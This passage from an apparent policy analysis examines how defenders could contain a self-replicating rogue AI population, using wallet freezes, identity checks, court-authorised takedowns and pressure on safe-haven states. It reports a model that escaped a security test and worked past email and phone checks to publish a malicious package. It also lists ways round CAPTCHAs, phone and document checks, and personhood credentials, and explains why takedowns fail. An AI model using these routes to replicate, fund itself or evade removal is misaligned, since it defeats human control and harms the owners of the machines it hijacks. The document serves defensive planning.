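These results depend on thin profits. If a copy earned $1,500 a day at the same costs, losing a quarter of its income would lower its b from 0.9 to 0.65, and defenders would have to freeze 90% of its income to stop it replicating. The threshold is also higher for models that are cheaper to run. A copy that earned $300 a day on a single GPU costing $36 a day could lose up to 88% of its income before it stopped replicating.

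The two exchange thefts give a rough range. If defenders froze 4% of the income, as they did with the Bybit money, R in the example would fall only from 2 to 1.84. At the Binance figure of 46%, it would fall to 0.16. A quiet population would probably lose closer to 4%, or even less, because it could swap its stablecoins daily and nobody would report its earnings as stolen.

The example also assumes that every copy loses the same share. If defenders instead find a quarter of the wallets and freeze everything in them, the copies using those wallets run out of money, but the rest keep multiplying at the full rate. Defenders therefore have to keep tracing new wallets as the population creates them.

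Occasionally freezing savings slows copying less than taking a steady share of income. In the example, a copy saves for ten days to start another. If defenders freeze all its savings at random, once every ten days on average, the wait for the next copy rises to about 17 days and b falls to 0.058. If the copy converts its income to ether every evening, each freeze would take at most one day's earnings, or about 10% of its income, and b would fall only to 0.08.

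Freezing wallets would make it harder for copies on hacked machines to buy accounts and services, but it wouldn't shut those copies down, because they don't pay rent for the machines. A population under financial pressure could therefore move from rented machines to hacked ones.

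## Identity checks and account controls

A population that moves to hacked machines to avoid rent still needs accounts to collect payments, buy services and receive messages. Companies check new customers before opening an account, and a rogue agent has no name, face or passport of its own. The evidence on how well these checks work comes from laboratory tests of AI models, one real incident in 2026, and North Korean workers who have for years used false identities to get remote jobs.

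### The accounts an agent needs

| Account | Usual checks | A way round them |
|---|---|---|
| Email | CAPTCHA, often a phone number | A disposable address from a provider that asks for neither |
| Phone number | Payment, and in many countries an identity document | A temporary number from an online rental service |
| Payments | Document and face checks at a bank or exchange | A cryptocurrency wallet, which needs no account |
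| Cloud or GPU rental | Payment card, phone number, sometimes documents | A reseller, or a seller that takes cryptocurrency |
| Freelance platform | Documents, a selfie or video call, then monitoring | A verified account that a person sells or rents out |
| Social or code-sharing platform | CAPTCHA, email or phone number, then monitoring | A hijacked account or a patiently built false profile |

Many of these accounts require another account first. In a security test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet through a configuration error and set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Anthropic later said the model was delayed because PyPI required an email address, email providers required a phone number, and a phone number cost money. The model tried to use payment credentials and looked for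 cryptocurrency, both without success. It finally found a free disposable-email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

About 1,300 of the session's 1,881 actions came between the plan and the upload. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10–34 hours, so the checks probably delayed the model by 7 to 24 hours. One lax provider was enough to get it through, and another copy could have registered much faster by going straight to that provider. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

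### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as picking out every picture of a bus, that should be easy for people and hard for software. In tests for *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93% of the puzzles and every AI agent fell far short. A year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The three best did as follows:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
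|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| Page with distracting content | 70% | 66% | 79% |
| Harder puzzles (five kinds) | 37% | 24% | 62% |
| Actions checked as well as the answer (eight kinds) | 26% | 45% | 24% |

In the last test, the page recorded each click and drag and rejected a correct answer if the record didn't fit a valid way of solving the puzzle. Without this check, Opus 4.6 had solved 88% of the same eight kinds of puzzle. Monitoring visitors' behavior therefore caught many agents that the puzzle alone would have let through. The researchers wrote their own rules, which may be easier or harder to satisfy than those of commercial systems. All three models also now have successors.

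Training can also close much of the gap with people. For *CaptchaArena* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Its success rate rose from 11% to 72%, compared with 94% for people and 49–69% for three closed models. An earlier version of the trained model solved 86% of the puzzles within five attempts. Before training, the model had often failed because it never submitted an answer. The researchers released the trained model, so a rogue agent could download it.

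Evidence on whether the strongest models can solve CAPTCHAs is mixed. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a restricted Claude model that took so long to pick out the odd shape that the puzzle expired. It also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs.

Designers keep inventing harder puzzles, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents 27 new kinds meant to stop AI agents. But new designs may not work for long. In a simulation in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026), a solver that learned from its own attempts recovered each time the operator altered the images.

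An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA can pay a commercial service to solve it. These services charge as little as $0.001 per puzzle, according to Anon, a software vendor. That price may deter a spammer who needs millions of nearly worthless accounts, but not an agent that needs ten good ones.

### Phone numbers, documents and faces

Texting a code to a phone number confirms that the customer can read messages sent to that number, but not who the customer is. Online services rent out temporary numbers for receiving these codes, often for less than a dollar. Platforms can block numbers they recognise as temporary or limit how many accounts use the same number, which makes each new account a little more expensive.

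Document checks are harder to pass. The customer photographs a passport or driving licence and films their own face. Software compares the two and may ask the customer to turn their head, to confirm that the camera is filming a live person. An agent would need a convincing picture of a document and a generated video to substitute for the camera's. In *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 tasks related to self-replication, five leading models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed the test and used simulated versions of outside services where possible, so the result is better evidence of the models' skills than of real companies' defences. The models tested were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

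Some identity checks have failed against simple fakes. In 2024, the news site 404 Media passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a fake ID from a website that sold each one for $15. A company can catch such fakes by checking the ID against government records, but a stolen identity would pass that check because its records are genuine.

AI developers have begun to use document checks too. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask consumer users of Claude for government identification and biometric data, Techzine reports. The change doesn't apply to business subscriptions, so an agent posing as a small company would avoid it.

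### North Korea's remote workers

The longest real-world test of false identities comes from North Korean IT workers, who have been getting remote jobs at US companies for about eight years. A worker applies under a stolen or purchased identity and asks the employer to send a laptop to a US address. A paid helper there plugs it in and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection. Investigators call a home with many of these laptops a laptop farm.

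In September 2026, US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies, including some in cybersecurity (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). The Justice Department charged 14 people in all (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

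The earnings average about $43,000 per company, enough to rent the two-GPU machine from the earlier examples for more than nine months. The national programme is far larger than this network. *North Korean Laptop Farm* (The Korea Daily, 2026) gives a figure of $800 million in its headline, presumably for the whole programme. In an earlier case, in 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm that served workers at more than 300 companies and brought in $17 million.

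Employers often discover these workers only after hiring them. KnowBe4, a US company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean who passed four video interviews and a background check. Its security software sent an alert when his new laptop began loading malicious programs. A worker who did only the work he was hired for might have stayed much longer.

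These cases show that false identities can pass hiring and payroll checks at hundreds of companies. The success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many applicants employers turned away. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an agent needs generated video or a human stand-in, whereas a North Korean worker can appear on camera. But an agent that takes freelance work on its own computer doesn't need anyone to look after a laptop.

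The North Korean IT worker scheme was vulnerable to police because it relied on homes, hardware and American helpers. In late October, the US Treasury also sanctioned two Russians accused of laundering about $3.5 million each for the workers (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). But security researchers expect the disruption from the raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. The organisers can recruit new helpers and buy new identities.

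### Credentials that prove someone is a person

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes a way for users to prove that they are real people without revealing who they are. Before granting a credential, an issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received one from it. This step, called enrolment, might involve a passport or a visit in person.

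In a typical design, the applicant's phone creates a secret number, s, and the issuer signs it in a scrambled form without seeing it. When a website later asks for proof, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the website's name:

pseudonym = F(s, website)

The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the website that the issuer signed the secret behind the pseudonym but reveals nothing else about that secret. Each person always has the same pseudonym on a given website, so the site can limit how many accounts they open and enforce bans. Two websites can't match their users, because F gives the same person an unrelated pseudonym on each site.

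This limit would make large populations more expensive. If a website allows two accounts per credential, a thousand copies that each need an account there must get credentials from 500 people. If each person can get credentials from three issuers, about 167 people are enough.

The credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. Someone could sell it or lend it to an agent. World, the largest project of this kind, has issued credentials to more than ten million people after scanning their irises. In 2023, CoinDesk reported that traders in China were selling World credentials for as little as $30. At that price, 500 credentials would cost $15,000, or $15 for each of the thousand copies, which is 1% of the $1,500 cost of a new copy in the earlier example. The price would rise if bans made credentials scarce. Issuers could also require a face scan at every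 use, which would make lending harder but reduce privacy.

Adoption of these systems is uneven. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of what users want from them, describes earlier ones such as Idena, a blockchain that gives its members a Turing test. Capable AI models undermine that approach. By the end of 2026, European Union countries are due to offer digital identity wallets that let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without showing a whole document. *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs* (Luis A., 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that it would work with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on a private replacement for CAPTCHAs. The replacement is meant to show that a visit isn't malicious, which is a weaker claim than that the visitor is a unique person.

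### Registered identities for AI agents

Another approach is to identify the agents. The leading design, Web Bot Auth, is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
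2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request and includes that web address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website decides whether to accept, limit or block agents from that address.

A valid signature proves that the request's signer holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether the agent is benign. An agent that a website blocks can set up a new address and start again. The draft isn't meant to prevent this, because its purpose is to help honest agents gain recognition. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a file where operators describe their agents' identity and purpose, but a rogue agent could fill one in too.

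A stricter registry could require a known company or person to take responsibility for each agent. If a registered agent misbehaved, the registry could cancel its key and shut out every copy using that key. A rogue agent would then have to steal a key, find a front company or pretend to be human. Pretending to be human is probably easiest, since an agent can leave out the signature and present itself as an ordinary browser. A website can refuse unregistered agents only if it can tell them from people, so registration would do little against rogue agents without CAPTCHAs, behavioural checks or personhood credentials.

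Companies have adopted Web Bot Auth, although the IETF working group's September draft of the standard is still a work in progress. Gupta's *Verify an AI Agent* reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI use it. CHEQ, which sells bot-detection software, also lists Shopify and Google, which announced their support in May and June 2026.

Other companies are making it easier for agents to sign up on their own. daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot* reports that Browser Use, which makes tools for AI agents, gives free access to any agent that solves a garbled maths problem too tedious for most people. A registry won't stop rogue agents from signing up with companies that want AI customers and don't ask who is behind each agent.

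### What the checks cost everyone else

Every check also turns away legitimate users. The United Nations University cites a company whose sign-up form completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after it replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. On those figures, the CAPTCHA had been losing the company a quarter of its potential sign-ups, though one case may not be typical.

Rogue agents would be rare among customers, so even an accurate check could refuse far more people than agents. Suppose a platform gets a million sign-ups a day, of which 100 come from rogue agents. A check that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly refuses 1% of people would stop 90 agents and about 10,000 people. The platform would then need staff or a second check to let those people in, and agents could use the same route.

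Document checks exclude people who lack official proof of identity, a group the World Bank estimates at about 800 million worldwide. The checks also create collections of sensitive data that attackers can steal. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

Personhood credentials would leave less data with each website, but they give the issuer a lot of power. A government that issued the only accepted credential could deny a dissident access to much of the internet by refusing to renew it. Having several competing issuers would reduce that danger but would let each person collect more credentials.

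Rules against unregistered agents would also affect researchers, archivists and others who have good reasons to run automated tools anonymously. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets websites admit wanted bots and limit their requests without linking each request to a particular sender. This would preserve some anonymous automation, but a rogue agent that obtained access could also use the system anonymously.

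### Higher costs and human helpers

Identity controls can make a capable agent's growth more expensive, but they don't stop an agent that has some money. In the earlier example, a new copy costs $1,500 to start and R is 2. If each new copy also needs $150 worth of accounts and identities, R falls only to about 1.8. Identity checks would have to add $1,500 to the cost of each copy to bring R down to 1.

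A human helper can be much more expensive than a fake document. A helper who takes a quarter of a copy's income would stop the population from growing, just as freezing that quarter would. A very profitable copy could afford the fee. Other copies could share a helper or a verified identity, but they would risk losing access together.

Strict checks therefore push a rogue AI population to rely on people who will pass face checks for it or lend it a bank account or an address. Police can question these helpers, search their homes and offer them lighter sentences for information about other copies, which they can't do with software.

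An agent can avoid both the checks and the need for paid helpers by taking over an account that a real person has already verified. Stricter sign-up rules make such accounts more valuable to steal. Platforms can respond by using passkeys, which tie a login to a secret stored on the owner's device, and by repeating the identity check when activity on an account suddenly changes. Unlike a paid helper, the owner of a stolen account has a reason to report the misuse.

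## Legal authority and the record of coordinated takedowns

Hosts, exchanges and platforms can close accounts on their own services, but they can't remove a copy of a rogue AI from a hacked computer that belongs to somebody else. In most countries, a company that broke into that computer to delete the copy would be committing a crime. Police need legal authority to do this, usually from a court, and they have obtained it many times to act against botnets and other malicious software. Nobody has yet taken down a rogue AI population, so the evidence on how well takedowns work comes from those aimed at crime run by people.

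### US warrants for computers in many places

Until late 2016, a US judge could generally authorise searches only in their own federal district, one of 94. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure then allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches outside the district in two situations. Rule 41(b)(6)(A) applies when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) applies to investigations of criminal damage to computers, if the damaged machines are in at least five districts. US law counts any impairment to a program or to data as damage.

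The rule allows investigators to search computers and "seize or copy" information, but it doesn't mention deleting anything. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, from December 2024, the FBI reasons that malware is both evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, so agents can seize it by deleting it.

US authorities took more than a decade to get this far. In 2011, before the amendment, the Justice Department used a civil court order to replace the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet. The substitute servers sent infected computers a command to stop running the malware. The malware started again at every reboot, and the FBI removed it only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

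Ten years later, foreign police went further against the Emotet botnet. They replaced a file on one of its servers, and infected computers downloaded the new version as a routine update. FBI agent Blair Newman (2021) explains in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that the file cut computers off from the criminals but left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed. In just over three weeks, about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 US computers that appeared to be infected received the file. Emotet was operating again by November 2021.

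In April 2021, the US Department of Justice (2021) asked a Texas court to let the FBI uninstall hackers' remote-access tools from Microsoft email servers. By January 2024, it was using court orders against a Russian military network of hundreds of hacked routers (*Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*).

### Lawsuits that take over domains

Companies can't apply for search warrants, but they can sue, and Microsoft has used lawsuits against botnets since 2010. Its lawyers sue unknown "John Doe" defendants, usually for computer intrusion and misuse of Microsoft's trademarks. They ask the judge for a temporary order without warning the defendants, who would otherwise move their servers. The order requires the companies that run domain endings such as .com to point the domains it lists at servers Microsoft controls. Infected computers then contact Microsoft instead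 of the criminals. The defendants can contest the order in court but rarely do.

A company can act this way without knowing who the criminals are. Microsoft used the method in December 2024, when it sued a group that was using stolen customer keys to sell access to Microsoft's AI service. However, a US court can compel only companies within its jurisdiction, and redirecting a domain doesn't remove anything from an infected computer.

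Domain seizures can also harm bystanders. In 2014, Microsoft took over 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives home users a fixed web address, because criminals were using some of the addresses. No-IP said millions of its legitimate users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

### European powers and cross-border requests

The Computer Crime Act III has given Dutch police an explicit hacking power since March 2019. A prosecutor needs permission from an investigating judge before officers may secretly enter a computer. To copy stored data or make it inaccessible, officers must be investigating an offence that carries at least eight years in prison or is on a government list. Making data inaccessible is close to what removing a rogue copy would require.

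French law is less explicit. Article 706-102-1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets a judge authorise investigators of organised crime to enter computers without the owners' knowledge and collect data, but it doesn't mention deletion. Even so, in 2019 French gendarmes replaced a control server in France used by a worm called Retadup, and made more than 850,000 infected computers, most of them outside France, delete the worm.

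The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime limits how police can obtain data stored in other member countries. They can collect it on their own only if it is public or if someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees. Otherwise, they need to make a formal request. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night, and police can ask another member to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare the request. In 2014, the committee that oversees the convention found that formal requests typically took six to 24 months. Even a rogue AI population that doubled monthly would grow 64-fold in six months.

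The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, sets up contact points and data preservation requests similar to those in the Budapest Convention. Its signatories include Russia and China, which never joined the Budapest Convention, but it takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. Neither treaty gives police a general right to delete software on computers in another country, and governments can refuse requests. Quick preservation requests would still help investigators trace other copies of a rogue AI.

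### The PlugX operation

PlugX is a malicious program that lets hackers steal files from Windows computers. The version the FBI removed spread on USB drives. The Justice Department says the Chinese government paid a hacking group, Mustang Panda, to develop it. Every infected computer contacted the same IP address for instructions, so anyone who controlled that address could send commands to all of them.

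| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sekoia, a French security company, gains control of the address |
| April 2024 | Sekoia announces that it could make the program delete itself |
| July 2024 | French police have control of the server |
| August 28, 2024 | A US court issues the first warrant, for 14 days |
| January 3, 2025 | The ninth and last warrant expires |
| January 14, 2025 | The Justice Department announces the operation |

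The security company Sekoia paid $7 for the IP address of a server used to control the PlugX malware, and saw 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses contact it each day, according to The Record. PlugX already contained a self-delete command, but sending it would have meant altering other people's computers in more than 170 countries. Sekoia therefore gave its data to police and national computer-emergency teams and let them decide whether to send the command, SecurityWeek reports. French authorities took control of the server in July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI then tested the command, confirmed that it didn't affect legitimate files, and asked a federal court in Pennsylvania for permission to use it.

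When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its IP address. If the address was American, the server sent the self-delete command. PlugX then erased its files and the settings that started it with Windows, stopped running and deleted itself. The warrant didn't allow agents to read or copy the owner's files or to change anything else. Agents asked the court to delay notice to the owners until January 11, 2025, because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the program. The FBI then notified owners through their internet providers.

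According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks. That is roughly 33 a day over 128 days. In December, the FBI told the court that the rate had been "consistent" and that numerous infected computers remained. If the same infected machines had been online throughout and no new infections had appeared, the daily number should have fallen as agents cleaned them. The steady rate suggests that other machines kept coming online or being infected from USB drives. The operation seems to have ended before the work was finished, because agents stopped renewing the warrant.

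SecurityWeek points out that the self-delete command also couldn't reach offline computers or USB drives that weren't plugged in. Plugging in a single infected drive could start the infection again.

Clean-up outside the United States depended on each government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks and 22 expressed interest in cleaning them, but only ten, about 6% of the countries with infections, went ahead. The Paris prosecutor's office supervised this part of the campaign, which sent the command to 5,539 IP addresses.

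Nearly a year passed between Sekoia gaining control of the address and the first US deletion. Little of that delay was technical, since the command already existed and Sekoia took a week to build the website through which countries could order clean-ups. If governments had agreed on a procedure beforehand, they could have acted much sooner.

### How long the effects last

The most thorough measurement of a takedown is in *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which stud two rounds of police seizures of booters. These are websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. On December 14, 2022, US, British and Dutch police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023, they seized 13 more.

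The researchers collected two years of attack records from decoy machines, a security company and the booters' own public counters. For each source, they modelled the weekly number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then tested whether the seizures had changed it. The table shows approximate weekly attacks before and after the first round of seizures. UDP attacks are the kind usually attributed to booters.

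| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys (UDP) | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoys (UDP) | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT, a security company (UDP) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| NETSCOUT (TCP, another type of attack) | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Booters' own counters (all types) | 55 million | 45 million |

All the drops except the one in TCP attacks were statistically significant. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20–40% and found it lasted about six weeks at most. These figures may overstate what police achieved, because attacks often fall around Christmas. The second round had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

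Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second round returned, typically within two days. Their operators had learned to move faster, and the median time from registering a new domain to reopening fell from eight hours to two. They also moved away from American companies, and the share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%.

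Visits to the reopened sites stayed 80–90% below their previous level, but the number of attacks recovered. New booters may have replaced the old ones, or customers may have found other ways to attack. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds.

Other studies have found similarly short effects. Vu and colleagues note that attacks also took about six weeks to recover after police seized 15 booter domains in 2018. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Edwards and colleagues on takedowns of spam botnets. Most of those takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but the effects tended to last longest when the takedown included a seizure. Ife and colleagues used download records from 12 million computer users to follow three malware operations that police and security companies targeted in late 2015. The operations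 responded by shifting their activity elsewhere or carrying on in defiance.

A rogue population could recover simply by copying itself. If a takedown removes a share q of the copies once and changes nothing else, a population with doubling time D returns to its old size after

D × log₂(1/(1 − q))

Removing 30% of the copies sets the population back by about half a doubling time. Removing 90% sets it back by 3.3 doubling times, which is three days if the population doubles daily, 23 days if it doubles weekly and about 100 days if it doubles monthly. A takedown has a lasting effect only if it also slows new copying or speeds up later removals, or if it leaves so few copies that defenders who can remove a fixed number per day can remove the rest faster than they multiply.

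### Operation Endgame

Police now repeat takedowns instead of relying on a single one. The largest campaign, Operation Endgame, began in May 2024 with action against several botnets. It targets software that criminals rent out for breaking into computers, because many ransomware gangs depend on it. Europol's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and its accounts of earlier phases give these results:

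| Phase | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | Arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | – | One main suspect arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | 14,971 hacked websites cleaned |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | 681 hacked websites cleaned |

The November 2026 figures come from *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). Police in nine countries took part. Investigators dismantled 102 servers linked to one target, StealC, which collects passwords from infected computers. They had already attacked StealC's network in June, along with Amadey, a related program that gains the first access to a computer. *Operation Endgame*, the Dutch police (Politie) announcement, reports that the servers seized in June held more than 24 million login credentials from at least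 384,000 computers.

Other targets have also returned. The May 2025 phase partly targeted groups that had re-emerged after the first phase. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot, another malware network, resurfaced after an earlier takedown. Counts of servers and domains measure what police did, not how much crime they prevented. Repeated action may still keep these networks smaller than they would be without it, but no one has measured this for Endgame as Vu and colleagues did for booters.

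Operation Endgame shows how quickly police can cooperate when they prepare together. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) lists eight countries that jointly planned the June action and carried out most of it in one week. Microsoft acted against StealC and Amadey at the same time. Simultaneous action matters because criminals who lose servers in one country can otherwise move to another before police there are ready.

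The two StealC actions of 2026 were nearly five months apart. If police removed 90% of a rogue population at that interval, it would still grow if it doubled faster than about every 44 days. To hold steady a population that doubled weekly, police would have to remove 90% of it about every three weeks.

### Applying these powers to rogue agents

A rogue population might have no operator to arrest. A clean-up could still work, as the PlugX operation did without the arrest of any Mustang Panda hackers. But arrests and the fear of them help explain why some criminals quit. After the first booter seizures, 23 of the 48 services never came back, and some operators wrote that the business had become too risky. A rogue agent faces no prison sentence, although people who help it do.

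A warrant could also be harder to justify legally if the agent has no operator. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) requires an investigation of criminal damage, and the underlying statute punishes "whoever" knowingly transmits a program and intentionally causes damage. A criminal who released an agent on purpose would fit that description. If the agent escaped by accident, perhaps no person intended the damage, and US law doesn't treat an AI system as a person. Related offences cover reckless damage, but they still require someone who intentionally broke in. No court has ruled on the point, though a judge might grant a warrant early on, while investigators don't know how the agent got out.

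Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers damaged computers, and a copy that rents a machine hasn't damaged it. Police could serve the provider with an ordinary warrant for its records, or ask it to close the account. But if the copy had broken no law, a court might have no grounds to force the provider to hand over the records or close the account.

PlugX was easy to remove because every infected computer got its instructions from one server. A rogue AI copy chooses its own next step, so it may never contact a control server. Copies might still share something that defenders could take over, such as the file stores OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages in July 2026. Without a shared service, police would have to enter each hacked machine separately or persuade its owner to clean it. The pace of removal would then depend on staff numbers, and a large population could grow faster than staff could remove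 copies.

Entering each machine also puts innocent owners at greater risk. The FBI tested one command against one known program. Rogue copies may differ from one another, as they did in the Palisade tests, so a command that is safe on one machine could delete a hospital's files on another. Investigators would have to test several clean-up methods, and they might reasonably prefer to disconnect a critical machine and let its owner repair it.

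A warrant must also describe what agents may seize. In the PlugX case, it could simply describe the malware on US computers that contacted one particular address. An order to delete every copy of Qwen3.6-27B would also cover copies run by honest users, so police would have to identify rogue copies by other signs, such as a wallet key or a connection to a known copy. Rogue copies on a hacked server are easier to identify because the owner can confirm that nobody there installed the model.

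### Who would be responsible

No government appears to have made any agency responsible for removing AI agents that nobody controls. In the United States, the FBI would probably lead, because a 2016 presidential directive puts it in charge of investigating and disrupting those behind major cyber incidents. The directive assigns the Department of Homeland Security to help victims. In Europe, national police and prosecutors would have to act, because Europol and Eurojust can coordinate them but can't seize servers themselves. Public bodies that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, know more about how the agents work but have no police powers.

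AI developers would often be the first to know that an agent had escaped. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. In that time, a population that doubled daily would grow 32-fold. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate and fine developers but has no authority to clean hacked computers.

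Responsibility is least clear for a rogue copy that pays its bills and draws no attention. Police investigate crimes, cyber agencies help victims, and AI regulators supervise companies. A copy with no victim and no known developer might fall outside the responsibilities of all three until it did some damage.

Several proposals would widen legal powers, though none is specifically about AI. The International Cybercrime Prevention Act, which US senators introduced in 2018 and again in 2021, would have let the Justice Department seek court orders against botnets used for a broader range of crimes. The government's existing power, which it used against Coreflood, mainly covers fraud and illegal interception. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a House bill of 2017 and 2019, would have let companies enter an attacker's computer to disrupt an attack if they told the FBI first. Neither bill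 became law. Letting companies do this would be risky against a rogue population, because the attacking machine often belongs to another victim.

Japan has adopted a power that comes closer to what would be needed against rogue agents. Under a law passed in May 2025, police and, in the most serious cases, the military may enter a server involved in a cyberattack and neutralise it, even if it is abroad. They need approval from an independent commission, or must inform it afterwards if there is no time to ask. Police can act when leaving the server alone could cause serious harm, so they don't have to identify a criminal first. A similar rule elsewhere would remove the difficulty over accidental escapes. Another country might still regard entry into a server on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty, and the rule probably wouldn't cover a copy that had harmed nobody.

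Some writers on AI safety have proposed a permanent team to shut down rogue AI, which would practise on simulated outbreaks. The team could draft warrants, agree procedures with foreign police and test clean-up tools in advance. It could be useful even without new legal powers, since in the PlugX operation, waiting for governments to decide took far longer than developing the means to delete the program.

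## States that do not cooperate

Even a well-prepared team has no authority over machines in another country. If that country's government can't or won't remove the copies there, the population can spread again from that country. No state is known to have sheltered a rogue AI population. The closest evidence comes from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about abuse.

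A small refuge can prevent eradication everywhere else. Suppose it holds 1,000 copies that nobody removes, and each starts a new copy abroad every 50 days, which makes 20 a day. Outside the refuge, each copy makes 0.05 new ones a day and defenders remove 15% of copies a day. On its own, the outside population would shrink by 10% a day and die out. With 20 arrivals a day, it settles at 200 copies, where the net daily loss equals the arrivals. Defenders can lower that number by removing copies faster or by blocking traffic from the refuge, but they can't get to zero while copies keep arriving.

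### Unable, indifferent or hostile

A government that can't act may lack trained investigators or a law that lets police enter a hacked computer. Outsiders can achieve the most in these states because the government has no reason to obstruct them. They can send specialists, pay for equipment and supply a tested removal tool. The US military's Cyber Command sends teams to look for intruders on the networks of countries that invite it, and did so in Albania after Iranian attacks in 2022. But supplying a tool may not be enough. In the PlugX campaign, governments only had to approve a ready-made clean-up, and more than half of those that expressed interest didn't go ahead.

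Other governments have the means to act but ignore complaints, perhaps because the victims live abroad or because officials profit from the host. Outsiders can then pressure the companies the host depends on. A host reaches the rest of the internet through larger "upstream" networks, often based in other countries, and these can disconnect it. In November 2008, two upstream networks cut off McColo, a Californian host popular with spammers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once but had recovered by the following spring. Governments can also impose sanctions, which bar their own banks, data centres and networks from dealing with the host.

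A government that protects rogue agents, or uses them against its rivals, may withstand this kind of pressure. Networks abroad can refuse traffic from the addresses involved, although copies can relay their messages through hacked machines elsewhere. Chip-exporting countries can restrict sales. Military and intelligence agencies can secretly break into the computers running the agents and delete copies. In 2020, according to press reports, US Cyber Command used a false update to cut off computers in TrickBot, a botnet run by Russian-speaking criminals, from its control servers, but the disruption was temporary. Secret deletion is hard to confirm because the agency can't ask a machine's owner to check that nothing is left. The host government may also treat the intrusion as an attack.

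Agents that follow a government's orders aren't rogue, but the government could lose control of them. It might then hide the loss instead of asking for help, especially if it had denied using the agents.

### What sanctions did to bulletproof hosts

The Record explains that these companies market themselves as bulletproof because they don't respond to victims' complaints or to legal filings. Several of the best known are Russian. In announcing one set of sanctions, the US State Department's spokesperson, Bruce (2025), in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, accused Russia of offering cybercriminals a "safe harbor". Western governments sanctioned four major hosts in 2025:

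| Host | First sanctions | Imposed by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | February 11 | US, UK, Australia | Dutch police took 127 servers offline that week |
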